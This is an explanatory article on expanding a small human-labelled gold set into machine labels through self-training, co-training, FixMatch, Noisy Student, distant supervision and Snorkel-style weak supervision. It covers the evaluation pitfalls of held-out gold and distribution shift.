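# Generative label amplifiers: expanding a small human gold set, and checking the labels when the data differ

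## What is a label amplifier, and what is the gold set for?

A label amplifier uses a small set of examples labelled by trusted people to label a much larger, unlabelled set. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "spam" for an email, "pneumonia" for an X-ray or "favours the tax" for a speech. Training machine-learning models and counting labels in research both usually require far more labels than people have time to produce. "Label amplifier" is not a standard term. These methods appear in the literature as self-training, weak supervision, distant supervision and annotation by language models.

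The moderators of an online forum might read 1,000 comments and mark each one abusive or acceptable, leaving another million unread. The 1,000 marked comments are the gold set, whose labels everyone agrees to treat as correct, and the unread million are the pool. The labeller is whatever assigns labels to the pool, whether a trained model, a list of banned words or a language model with a prompt. The labels it assigns are called machine labels.

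Treating the gold labels as correct is a convention. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that even careful gold sets may contain errors, and that human annotators will disagree on subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech. If two moderators would agree on only 85 comments in 100, a labeller that matches one of them on 99 has probably learned that moderator's habits as well as the rule.

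### Where the methods come from

The idea goes back at least to Scudder (1965), who analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern, first with a teacher supplying the answers and then with the machine's own output replacing them, in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*. The self-taught version never converges to the best possible detector, but Scudder found that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

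In 1995, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* applied a similar loop to ambiguous words. His text contained 7,538 occurrences of "plant", meaning either a living thing or a factory. Two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", were enough to label 188 of them. A classifier trained on those 188 repeatedly labelled the further cases on which it was most confident and retrained on the enlarged set. Over twelve words, the method averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand-tagged text. The comparison slightly favours Yarowsky's method, which also used the tendency of a word to keep one sense within a document, while the hand-trained classifier did not. Without that help, his method reached 95.5%. The method needed little human labelling, but checking it still required people to tag every occurrence by hand, so Yarowsky tested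 only twelve words.

Both works belong to semi-supervised learning, which trains models on labelled and unlabelled data together. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes self-training as one of the field's earliest approaches and states the usual assumption that the unlabelled examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. For the forum, this means assuming that the million comments are like the ones the moderators have already read.

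Weak supervision has different origins. It combines votes from cheap, unreliable sources such as keyword rules, databases and crowd workers, each of which can vote on a label or abstain. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) traces some of its techniques to a 1979 method for estimating how reliable individual human annotators are. The survey also treats distant supervision, which takes its labels from an existing database, as a source that weak supervision can use. Annotation by language models is the newest branch, and much of the work on its errors comes from social scientists and statisticians who want to count things.

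### Two meanings of "generative"

"Generative" has an older meaning and a newer one in this literature. In the older sense a generative model is a probability model of how the data arose. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) sets out the version that weak supervision uses: every comment has a true label that nobody observes, and this hidden label gives rise to the noisy votes, each source having its own chance of being wrong. To fit the model, one looks for the reliabilities that make the observed votes most probable. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, one maximises

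P(L; θ) = Σ_Y P(L, Y; θ),

where L is the table of votes, Y the hidden true labels and θ the parameters that describe the sources. The sum runs over every possible assignment of true labels, since nobody has seen the real one. A model of this kind writes no text at all.

In the newer sense, a generative model produces content. A language model can label a given comment "abusive", or it can write twenty abusive comments about a football referee, each with its label already known. It is also a probability model, but its probabilities concern the next piece of text, and no part of it represents how often its labels disagree with the moderators'. The two kinds of generative model can work together. *Language Models in the Loop* uses prompts as voters, and *SALUS* (2026), a system for finding mistakes in benchmarks of database queries, passes noisy votes to a "generative label model" in the older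 sense.

### Three jobs for a gold label

Developers can use the moderators' labels to build the labeller, by training a model on them, quoting a few as examples in a prompt, or writing rules based on the insults that recur in them. They can also use the labels to set thresholds. Most labellers give a score along with a label, and somebody must decide whether a comment scoring 0.7 should be flagged, sent to a human or dropped. Finally, they can audit the output by comparing machine labels with human ones to learn how often the labeller errs.

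Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a moderation system that uses separate data for teaching and for setting thresholds. It stores labelled posts from a training set as precedents and labels a new post by a vote among the most similar ones. Each precedent has its own similarity threshold, which the engineers calibrate on a validation set by weighing the violations it helps to catch against the safe posts it wrongly flags. Reserving labels for such decisions can help even when labels are very scarce. Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, simulated a predictor that was already perfect and a learner with 20 labelled points. Always applying the learner's "correction" produced a mean squared error of 0.0335. Using separate points to decide whether to apply it reduced the error to 0.0027.

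If all 1,000 comments were used for both training and testing, a model could score well by memorizing them. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, a 1962 Bell Labs paper, already described testing as a separate stage that uses different samples from those used in the design.

Choosing the prompt that scores best on the gold set also tends to inflate its measured accuracy, even though the choice changes nothing inside the model. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 200 gold comments, chance alone will typically move each score by about two points, and if these errors were independent, the best of the ten would score around 93%. Reporting that score would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about three points. Fang and colleagues call this the winner's curse. To guard against it, they use 10–20% of the gold labels for writing and revising prompts, 40–60%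 for choosing among a fixed list of candidates, and 20–30% for a final measurement.

Suppose the forum uses 300 gold comments as examples for the labeller, 200 to set its thresholds and 500 to audit it. The first two groups are training gold, because setting thresholds tunes the labeller just as examples do. The 500 are held-out gold only until someone uses the audit results to change the labeller. If the moderators rewrite the prompt to fix errors the audit revealed, they need fresh gold comments for the next audit. Holding comments out for an audit also leaves fewer for training the labeller.

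### Counting the errors

Suppose 50 of the 500 held-out comments are abusive. Comparing the moderators' labels with the labeller's gives a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of correct and assigned label.

| | Labeller: abusive | Labeller: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators: abusive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Moderators: acceptable | 18 | 432 | 450 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of abusive comments that the labeller flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of acceptable comments that it does not flag (432 of 450, or 96%). Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive (40 of 58, or 69%). Overall accuracy is 94.4%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a labeller that called every comment acceptable would reach 90% without catching any abuse.

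Precision depends on how common abuse is, so balancing the gold set can distort it. Fang and colleagues advise balancing across categories so that a few common ones do not dominate the evaluation. If the moderators had held out 250 abusive and 250 acceptable comments, the same labeller would have flagged 200 of the abusive comments and 10 of the acceptable ones, for a precision of 95%. But in a pool where one comment in ten is abusive, its precision is 69%. A balanced gold set is good for measuring sensitivity, but it can greatly overstate precision when abuse is rarer in the pool.

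### How the pool can differ

A balanced gold set differs from the pool by design. More often the difference is unintended, as when the moderators labelled last spring's comments but the pool dates from the autumn. Any such difference is a distribution shift. The joint probability of a comment x and its correct label y can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the main kinds of shift by which factor changes.

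In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. This would happen if the forum opened to Portuguese speakers. A threat in Portuguese breaks the same rule as a threat in English, so the correct label for any given comment doesn't change, but the labeller may get it wrong because the training gold contains no Portuguese. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then applied to cartoons.

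In **label shift**, the class shares p(y) change but the content within each class stays similar. The moderators ban some offenders, and abuse falls from 10% of comments to 2%, with the remaining abuse much like the old. The labeller's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It catches 16,000 of the 20,000 abusive comments in the million, but it also flags 4% of the 980,000 acceptable ones, or 39,200. Its precision drops from 69% to 29% even though the labeller has not changed.

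**Concept shift** changes the correct label for the same input. For example, when the forum adopts a rule against mocking people's appearance, comments that used to be acceptable become abusive. Lu and colleagues built a dataset around such a policy change on the platform Xiaohongshu, which gave 10,000 of 50,000 posts a different label although their content stayed the same. A labeller that reproduced every old label would now be wrong on a fifth of the posts, but would still get a perfect score in an audit against the old gold labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating class shares, calls this the hardest kind of shift, and its authors knew of no such method designed to counter it.

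Real changes rarely fit a single type of shift, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives a taxonomy with a residual category for those that fit none of the three. Covariate and label shift can also have different effects on how likely an ambiguous comment is to be abusive. For example, "you're dead" might be a threat or a joke between gamers. Under covariate shift, its chance of being abusive stays the same. Under label shift, the chance falls because threats have become rarer and jokes have not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, make the same point with a cough, which is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. They add that correcting a model from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about what stayed the same. For instance, the moderators' dashboard shows flags falling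 from 11.6% of comments to 5.5%, which could mean that abuse has declined or that abusers have switched to insults the labeller does not recognise.

### Training a student, or counting

How accurate the machine labels must be depends on their use. One use is to train a student, a second model that learns from the machine labels and then does the task itself. A student can tolerate many scattered errors, because no single error recurs often enough to teach it a false rule. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Testing the student on held-out gold data is a fairly direct check.

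*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of compliance with accounting standards, trained one component of a system twice, once on 1,616 human-labelled pairs and once on 4,930 pairs that several language models had labelled unanimously. The confidence intervals for the two versions overlapped on the same 1,326 test items. The version trained on machine labels did better on regulations absent from training, while the version trained on human labels did better on regulations already seen. The result is encouraging for machine labels, but the test included only 25 unseen regulations, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds of label are equally good.

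The other use is to compute a total or test a hypothesis, and here even a fairly accurate labeller can produce seriously wrong results. If 10% of the million comments are abusive, the labeller in the table flags 116,000 when the truth is 100,000. Errors in comparisons can be harder to notice. Suppose half the comments come from a sports board and half from a politics board, equally abusive at 10%, and the labeller labels some friendly swearing about sport as abuse. Specificity is 94% on the sports board and 98% on the politics board, so it flags 13.4% of sports comments and 9.8% of politics comments. With half a million comments on each side, that difference would be overwhelmingly significant in any standard test, even though the true rates are equal. Adding more machine labels would narrow the error bars without correcting the error. An audit that pooled the two boards would not reveal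 the problem, because it would still put specificity at about 96%.

Errors unrelated to anything else do less harm. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, random noise in a predictor shrank an estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29, where the true value was 0.50, making a real relationship look weaker. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also distinguishes errors that mainly weaken an estimate from correlated errors, which leave it wrong however large the sample. For this use, human labels therefore have to show the direction of the errors as well as their number. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a limited number of human labels in this way to correct a language model's estimate of how common an attribute is in a body of texts.

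*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the danger. It repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The strongest models in the study led to wrong conclusions on about 31% of the hypotheses. Those models are now more than a year old, and models that labelled better did have a lower risk of wrong conclusions. But labelling performance accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in that risk, while the characteristics of the task accounted for 21%. Using 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%, while mixing human and machine labels without a statistical correction gave a rate of 30–40%.

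## How does a model trained on the gold set label the rest?

The most direct way to label the pool is to train a model on the gold set and run it on everything else. Self-training goes one step further and adds the model's own predictions to its training data. On the forum, where 500 of the moderators' comments are available for training and the other 500 stay locked away for the audit, it works like this:

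1. Train a classifier on the 500 gold comments.
2. Run it on the million unread comments, recording a label and a probability for each.
3. Keep the labels whose probability is above a threshold, such as 0.95, and leave the other comments unlabelled.
4. Train a new classifier on the gold comments and the kept pseudo-labels together.
5. Return to step 2 with the new classifier, and stop when the set of kept labels no longer changes.

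The loop can teach the classifier clues that the gold comments do not contain. Suppose "pathetic" usually signals abuse in the gold comments, "clown" never appears in them, and the two words often appear together in the pool. The classifier confidently labels the comments with both words as abuse because of "pathetic", and after retraining it also flags comments that contain "clown" without "pathetic". Yarowsky's program learned new clues to the meaning of "plant" in this way. It started with the seed words "life" and "manufacturing", but by the end it ranked the phrase "plant growth" and a nearby "car" above both as evidence.

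Mistakes spread in the same way. If fans affectionately call their goalkeeper a clown, a classifier that treats "clown" as a clue can mislabel thousands of comments, which then become training data for the next classifier. Yarowsky therefore kept every pseudo-label provisional, returning a case to the unlabelled set if its probability fell below the threshold in a later round. He also varied the threshold at random and widened the stretch of text that the program examined, to dislodge entrenched wrong clues.

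Poor seed words could still lead to inaccurate labels. With only two seed words for "sake" (a benefit or a Japanese drink), accuracy was 59.6%, below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common meaning. Seeds taken from dictionary definitions raised accuracy to 95.8%.

### Co-training

A classifier that learns only from its own predictions has no independent check on them. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used two classifiers to find the home pages of university courses. One read the words on a page, and the other read only the words in links pointing to it. In each round, both added their most confident labels to a shared training set, so the page classifier could learn new vocabulary from pages that the link classifier had labeled. On the forum, one classifier might read a comment's text and the other the replies to it.

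Blum and Mitchell started with 12 labelled pages. Over 30 rounds, a page classifier and a link classifier added 240 pseudo-labels, and the error rate of the two combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page classifier's own error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. The test was small, with 263 pages in each of five random splits of one dataset, and Blum and Mitchell called the results preliminary.

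They also proved that co-training can start from a very weak classifier if the two views are conditionally independent. This means that once you know whether a page is a course page, the words in its links give you no further information about the words on the page. The link classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the page classifier's training labels, which can be averaged out with enough unlabelled pages. The link classifier only has to flag a larger share of course pages than of other pages. On the forum, a reply classifier that flagged 25% of abusive comments and 3% of acceptable ones would qualify.

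This result is almost too good to be true, since a weak initial predictor and a large pool of unlabeled data would give any desired accuracy. Blum and Mitchell remarked that the theorem could be taken as a reason to doubt that real data ever satisfy the condition exactly.

### Pseudo-labels and FixMatch

Neural networks made it possible to merge the rounds into a single training run. In Lee's 2013 "pseudo-label" method, the network predicts a class for each unlabelled item during training. If the probability is high enough, the network immediately trains on the predicted class as the correct label.

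This method works poorly on its own when labels are scarce, because the network mostly trains on answers it already gives with confidence. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 250 labels, the network got 49.8% of the test images wrong.

FixMatch makes the exercise harder. It takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the network to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is ℓ_s + λℓ_u, where

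ℓ_s = (1/B) Σ_b H(p_b, p(y | α(x_b)))

ℓ_u = (1/M) Σ_b 1[max(q_b) ≥ τ] · H(q̂_b, p(y | A(u_b))).

The first sum runs over a batch of B gold images x_b with labels p_b, and the second over a batch of M pool images u_b. p(y | ·) is the network's predicted probabilities. The light alteration α flips an image or shifts it by up to 12.5%, while the heavy alteration A applies random distortions and blanks out part of the image. For each pool image, q_b is the prediction on the lightly altered copy and q̂_b is its most probable class. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if that class's probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. H is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label.

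Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1, with 64 gold images and 448 pool images in each batch. Suppose the network assigns a lightly shifted photograph a 0.97 probability of being a cat. "Cat" becomes its pseudo-label, and if the distorted copy gets only 0.60 for "cat", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. A photograph whose top class reaches only 0.90 adds nothing to ℓ_u. Few images pass the threshold early in training, so the network trains on easy pool images first and on more of the pool as its confidence grows.

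With the same 250 labels, FixMatch cut the error to 5.1%. With 40 labels, four per class, the error was 11.4%, though results varied a lot with the choice of images. The heavy distortion was essential. When Sohn and colleagues replaced it with the light alteration, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance. Lowering the threshold far below 0.95 raised the error by more than 1.5 percentage points, while raising it to 0.99 did little harm, which suggests that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number. However, the 0.95 is the network's own score, not the share of accepted labels that are correct, and guaranteeing a given share requires held-out gold labels.

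Sohn and colleagues also tried one gold image per class. When they chose the ten images at random, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. Training on the most typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while training on a set of outliers gave 10%, no better than guessing. With so few labels, the choice of items to label can matter as much as the algorithm. All these figures were measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 labelled test images, so although the method needed few human labels for training, checking it still required thousands.

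### Noisy Student

FixMatch's network supplies its own labels while it is still learning. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, went back to labelling and training in separate rounds. They trained a teacher model on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and used it to label 300 million other images. They dropped images on which a labelling model had a confidence of 0.3 or less and balanced the number of images per class. Then they trained a larger student model on the gold labels and pseudo-labels, made that student the next teacher, and repeated these steps.

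The large model reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the human labels alone. Three rounds of self-training raised this to 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%, although the last round also used a higher ratio of unlabelled to labelled images. The gold set had over a million labels, so the result showed that self-training could help even when labels were plentiful.

The teacher labeled clean images, while the student trained on distorted ones with parts of its network randomly switched off. Xie and colleagues tested how much this noise mattered by using the same architecture for teacher and student. With a large pool, the teacher scored 84.0%, a noisy student 85.1%, and a student trained without noise on the pool images 84.3%. With a pool of 1.3 million images, the student without noise scored 83.2%, slightly below its teacher's 83.3%. Adding noise to the teacher as well lowered the student's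 accuracy, so the student benefits when the teacher labels without noise and only the student's training is noisy.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student can outperform the model that produced its labels, even when no human has added any information, because the pool provides extra information about which items resemble one another.

Suppose the teacher labels 100 abusive comments, all variations on the same insult, and gets 80 right. A smooth student, meaning one that gives similar items the same label, matches the most pseudo-labels by labelling all 100 as abusive, which is correct. If the teacher had labelled only 40 correctly, the same student would label all 100 incorrectly.

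A large network could instead memorise the 20 exceptions. Distorting the inputs makes this harder, because a distorted version of one comment may look like a distorted version of another, and the student must then give both the same answer.

The example also shows that the student's accuracy depends on how the teacher's errors are distributed, not just on how many there are. Suppose the pool contains ten such groups, or 1,000 comments, and the teacher labels 800 correctly. If it gets 80 right in every group, the student gets all 1,000 right. If instead three groups have only 40 correct labels each, and the other seven share the remaining 20 errors, the teacher is still 80% accurate, but the student gets all 300 comments in those three groups wrong and its accuracy falls to 70%. An auditor who measured only the teacher's overall accuracy could not distinguish the two cases.

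### The expansion assumption

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They call two items neighbours if small alterations of each can produce overlapping results. For a set of items V, let N(V) be V together with all its neighbours, and let P_i(V) be the share of class i that lies in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V that makes up at most a share a of it obeys

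P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c·P_i(V), 1}.

If c is 4, for example, the neighbourhood of any 5% of the abusive comments must cover at least 20% of the class. No small group of abusive comments can then be cut off from the rest, so correct labels can spread to the whole class. Another condition, separation, keeps labels from spreading between classes by requiring that alterations change the true class of at most a small share μ of items.

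The theorem applies when the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class and the expansion factor for sets of that size is above 3. Let c be that factor or, if smaller, one divided by the largest share of any class that the teacher mislabels. The student is the classifier that best combines agreement with the pseudo-labels and consistency under alterations. Its error then satisfies

Err(student) ≤ [2/(c − 1)]·Err(teacher) + [2c/(c − 1)]·μ.

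If the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, with c = 5 and μ = 0.1%, the student's error is at most 5.25%. When c is just above 3, the first factor is close to 1, so the bound shows almost no improvement over the teacher.

The proof is a more careful version of the majority-vote argument. If the student repeats many of the teacher's mistakes, expansion guarantees that those items have even more neighbours in the same class that the teacher labelled correctly. A consistent student must give those neighbours the wrong label too, so it disagrees with the teacher on all of them. It would match the pseudo-labels better by giving every item its true label, since it would then disagree only on the teacher's mistakes. A student that fits the pseudo-labels as well as possible therefore cannot repeat too many of those mistakes.

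The bound is conservative. Suppose the 100 comments with 80 correct labels made up a whole class, all were neighbours of one another, and the teacher did equally well on the other classes. Then c would be 5 and the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 10%, while the majority vote would give zero error. The bound is higher because the theorem also covers cases where the wrong labels are clustered and have fewer correct neighbours.

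Held-out gold labels from the pool can show whether the teacher mislabels less than a third of each class. Expansion is much harder to check because it concerns the entire population of possible items, and the items in a real sample are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues could examine it only for artificial photographs from an image generator, where they could search everything the generator could produce for neighbours of a misclassified picture. Their theorem also holds when the gold set and pool come from different distributions, but the limit of one third applies to the teacher's errors on the pool, and a difference between the distributions can easily increase those errors.

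In FixMatch, teacher and student are the same network. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the version of the bound for this case, which follows from setting the two errors equal and solving:

Err ≤ [2c/(c − 3)]·μ.

The teacher's error no longer appears in the bound, so in principle the network could correct nearly all its mistakes. But the result still requires the network to get less than a third of each class wrong, and the bound weakens quickly as c approaches 3, from 5 times μ when c is 5 to 32 times μ when c is 3.2.

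There are similar theoretical results for simpler models. Amini and colleagues describe an analysis of linear classifiers in which self-training finds the correct boundary with fewer labelled examples than training on labelled examples alone would need, if the initial classifier is good enough and the unlabelled pool is large enough.

### Generative models of inputs and labels

Self-training uses the structure of the pool indirectly, by learning from its own predictions, whereas a generative model describes that structure explicitly. In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) modelled each image x of a handwritten digit as generated by a neural network from two inputs: a label y, which is the digit, and hidden variables z, which describe the handwriting.

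For a gold image, the label is known, and the model only has to find a style that explains the picture. Let L(x, y) be the cost of explaining picture x as digit y, formally an upper limit on −log p(x, y). For a pool image, the model considers every possible digit:

U(x) = Σ_y q(y | x)·L(x, y) − H(q(y | x)).

Here q(y | x) is a second network's estimate of the probability of each digit, and H, with a single argument, is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. Training minimises the sum of L over the gold images plus the sum of U over the pool. If L for an unlabelled image of a 7 is higher with the label 2 than with the label 7, training moves q towards 7. Kingma and colleagues added an ordinary classification loss on the gold images, because otherwise q would learn nothing directly from the human labels. After training, q can label the pool.

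This method needs no confidence threshold. An ambiguous image still contributes to training, with its probability divided among several digits, whereas FixMatch ignores it until the network is nearly certain. With 100 labelled digits, the best version of the model, which first compressed the images into simpler features, had an error of 3.33%. Without the compression, the error was 11.97%. A convolutional neural network, a standard type of image classifier, had an error of 22.98%.

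The drawback is that the model has to account for the whole picture, including details irrelevant to the label. On photographs of house numbers, which vary far more than digits on a plain background, the error was 36% even with 1,000 labels. Computing time also grows with the number of classes, because the model must evaluate each class for every unlabelled image.

A fitted model can also make new examples. Kingma and colleagues held the style variables fixed and changed the label, which produced all ten digits in the same handwriting. Later image generators trained with few labels often combine this approach with pseudo-labels. A classifier trained on a small gold set labels the pool, and a generator learns from those labels to produce images of a requested class. If the classifier makes a systematic mistake, the generator can learn it and produce images that don't match the requested class.

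### Self-training with pretrained models

Many recent systems start with a pretrained model, which has learned general features from data without human labels. The unlabeled pool can then be used first for pretraining and later for pseudo-labeling.

Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, used a model trained on expert labels to label more recordings from a rainforest in Indonesia. Experts had marked the time and pitch of every animal sound in 24 hours of audio from one site, and about 660 more hours were unlabelled. The researchers first trained a network to fill in hidden patches of the unlabelled recordings. They then added a detector, trained it on the experts' labels and ran it on the unlabelled audio. They kept its confident detections as pseudo-labels, giving less weight to the less certain ones. Finally, they retrained the detector on the pseudo-labels for variety and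 then on the expert labels to correct errors. They repeated the labelling and retraining once or twice.

They measured performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when both precision and sensitivity are high.

| Test recordings | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Rainforest, same day and site as the gold set | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Rainforest, other days | 0.43 | 0.56 |
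| Spanish birds, same conditions as the gold set | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Spanish birds, other days | 0.59 | 0.65 |

After self-training, the detector found 46% of the animal sounds on new days in the rainforest, up from 30%, with a modest loss of precision. But it became worse on the day the experts had labelled. If Xu and colleagues had tested only on held-out gold from that day, they would have concluded that self-training was harmful, even though it helped on the recordings they needed it for. Pretraining and a better detector design had already produced much of the improvement on the new days. There, a comparable detector that started from a general-purpose audio model scored 0.33, and the best of the detectors without audio pretraining scored 0.17.

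Tian and colleagues show that a fixed confidence threshold tends to let through more pseudo-labels from common classes, so a model trained on them can become steadily worse at recognising rare ones. On a forum where one comment in ten is abusive, most of the confident labels will be "acceptable". They add a second classifier, used only in training, that accepts more pseudo-labels from rare classes. It shares its features with the main classifier, which makes the final predictions. This lets in more wrong labels, but Tian and colleagues rely on an effect that Wei and colleagues described, in which correctly labelled neighbours outweigh wrongly labelled ones.

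*Towards Robust Pseudo-Label Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is about labelling every pixel of an image. In this field the teacher is often a running average of the student's recent versions, which keeps the pseudo-labels from changing abruptly. Filtering out uncertain pixels tends to leave only easy ones, so Li and colleagues try to keep the part of a doubtful label that is probably right. They give each class a string of binary digits, which can be thought of as answers to questions such as whether the animal has hooves. When the teacher is uncertain whether a pixel belongs to a sheep or a cow, the digits that the two classes share are still reliable, so the student can learn from those.

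## How are rules, databases and other noisy sources turned into labels?

People often have knowledge that would help to label the pool but isn't in the form of labelled examples, such as a biographical database that lists birthplaces, or a moderator's knowledge of which insults are popular this month. Weak supervision turns this knowledge into machine labels. It can do this without a gold set, but then it is hard to tell how good the labels are.

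### Labels from a database

Distant supervision labels text using facts already in a database. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) used Freebase, a public database, to train a program that finds facts in Wikipedia. Freebase recorded that Virginia contains Richmond, so every sentence naming both places became a training example for "contains". With 1.8 million facts of 102 kinds, this method could label sentences from 800,000 articles without anyone reading them. The negative examples were random pairs of names that Freebase did not connect.

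The phrase "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" is a good example of one place containing another. But Freebase also recorded that France contains Nantes, so the same procedure picks up a sentence about the Edict of Nantes helping the Protestants of France, which has nothing to do with where Nantes is. Mintz and colleagues relied on the volume of data to outweigh such sentences, and combined the evidence from every sentence that named the same pair. Their program extracted 10,000 facts not already in Freebase, with a precision of 67.6%. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked predictions for each kind of fact, human raters accepted about 91% of the birthplaces but only 46% of the film directors, perhaps because sentences about directors look much like sentences about writers and producers.

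Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often the database gives a sentence the wrong label. For three kinds of fact, they read 100 sentences from Wikipedia and 100 from the *New York Times* that named a connected pair, and counted those that did not state the fact.

| Fact in the database | *New York Times* | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
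| Nationality | 38% | 20% |
| Place of birth | 35% | 20% |
| One place contains another | 20% | 10% |

The average error is 31% for the newspaper and 17% for Wikipedia (the paper's text gives 13% for Wikipedia, which does not match its table). The database facts were equally true for both collections, but they were worse labels for the newspaper because newspapers mention a person and a country together for many reasons and rarely state the person's nationality. Wikipedia articles set out basic facts about their subjects, and much of Freebase came from them.

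These errors follow a pattern, so a student model can learn them. Freebase recorded that Roger McNamee founded the investment firm Elevation Partners, and a newspaper sentence described him as "a managing director at Elevation Partners". A student model trained on that sentence may learn to label managing directors as founders.

Riedel and colleagues weakened the assumption that every sentence naming a pair states the fact, and assumed only that at least one does. Their model has a hidden yes-or-no variable for each sentence, and training rewards it for marking at least one of a pair's sentences as stating the fact. If another article reports that McNamee founded the firm, the model can leave the "managing director" sentence unmarked. Precision rose from 87% to 91% on the 1,000 highest-ranked predictions, and from 45% to 72% on the 100 highest-ranked "founded" predictions. The change doesn't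 help when a pair appears in only one sentence, because the two assumptions are then identical.

People had to check these predictions by hand, because an incomplete database is a poor substitute for held-out gold. When Riedel and colleagues scored their program against facts held back from Freebase, its precision looked much lower, since many of its apparent mistakes were true facts that Freebase lacked.

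### Labelling functions

A database is only one possible source, and most tasks have several that overlap and disagree. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed writing each source as a labelling function, a small program that looks at an item and either votes for a label or abstains. The forum's moderators might write three:

- If the comment contains a word from a list of slurs, vote "abusive". Otherwise abstain.
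- If at least three readers have reported the comment, vote "abusive". Otherwise abstain.
- If the author has posted for five years without a warning, vote "acceptable". Otherwise abstain.

Abstaining lets people use a clue that works in only one direction. A slur is good evidence of abuse, but many abusive comments contain no slur, so its absence shouldn't count as a vote for "acceptable".

A label model, the older kind of generative model described earlier, then combines the votes. In the simplest version, each function has a probability β of voting and a probability α of being right when it votes. It votes correctly with probability βα, votes wrongly with probability β(1 − α) and abstains with probability 1 − β. The model assumes that the functions err independently given the true label, so it multiplies these probabilities across functions. Fitting the model to the votes gives estimates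 of α and β.

Ratner and colleagues tested this on three systems for extracting facts from news and scientific articles. Their developers had arranged the rules in a fixed order and used the first one that gave a label. Feeding the same rules to a label model instead raised F1 by 0.023 on average. One system improved even though it had only seven rules, which labelled under 8% of the items.

They also proved that, with a fixed set of functions, the student's error falls as the pool grows, at the same rate as it would with more human labels. This requires that the label model describes the votes correctly and that, once you know the votes on a comment, its text carries no further information about its label. Three crude rules about slurs, reports and account age are unlikely to meet the second condition.

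### Snorkel

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned data programming into a complete system. Users write labelling functions, a label model combines their votes into a probability for each label, and a student model trains on those probabilities. If the label model gives a comment a 0.7 probability of being abusive, the student's loss is 0.7 times the loss for "abusive" plus 0.3 times the loss for "acceptable". Doubtful labels therefore push the student less strongly towards either label.

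The student can label items on which every labelling function abstained. One medical sentence described myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". All 33 functions abstained on whether magnesium had caused the disease, but the student correctly identified the link from patterns it had learned elsewhere.

Snorkel's F1 scores on four extraction tasks show what each stage contributed. The baseline is an earlier set of text-matching rules for the health records and distant supervision for the other tasks.

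| Task | Baseline | Label model | Student | Student trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 0.176 | 0.338 | 0.541 | – |
| Pain in health records | 0.722 | 0.749 | 0.814 | – |
| Chemicals causing disease | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.453 | 0.473 |
| Married couples in the news | 0.154 | 0.574 | 0.542 | 0.542 |

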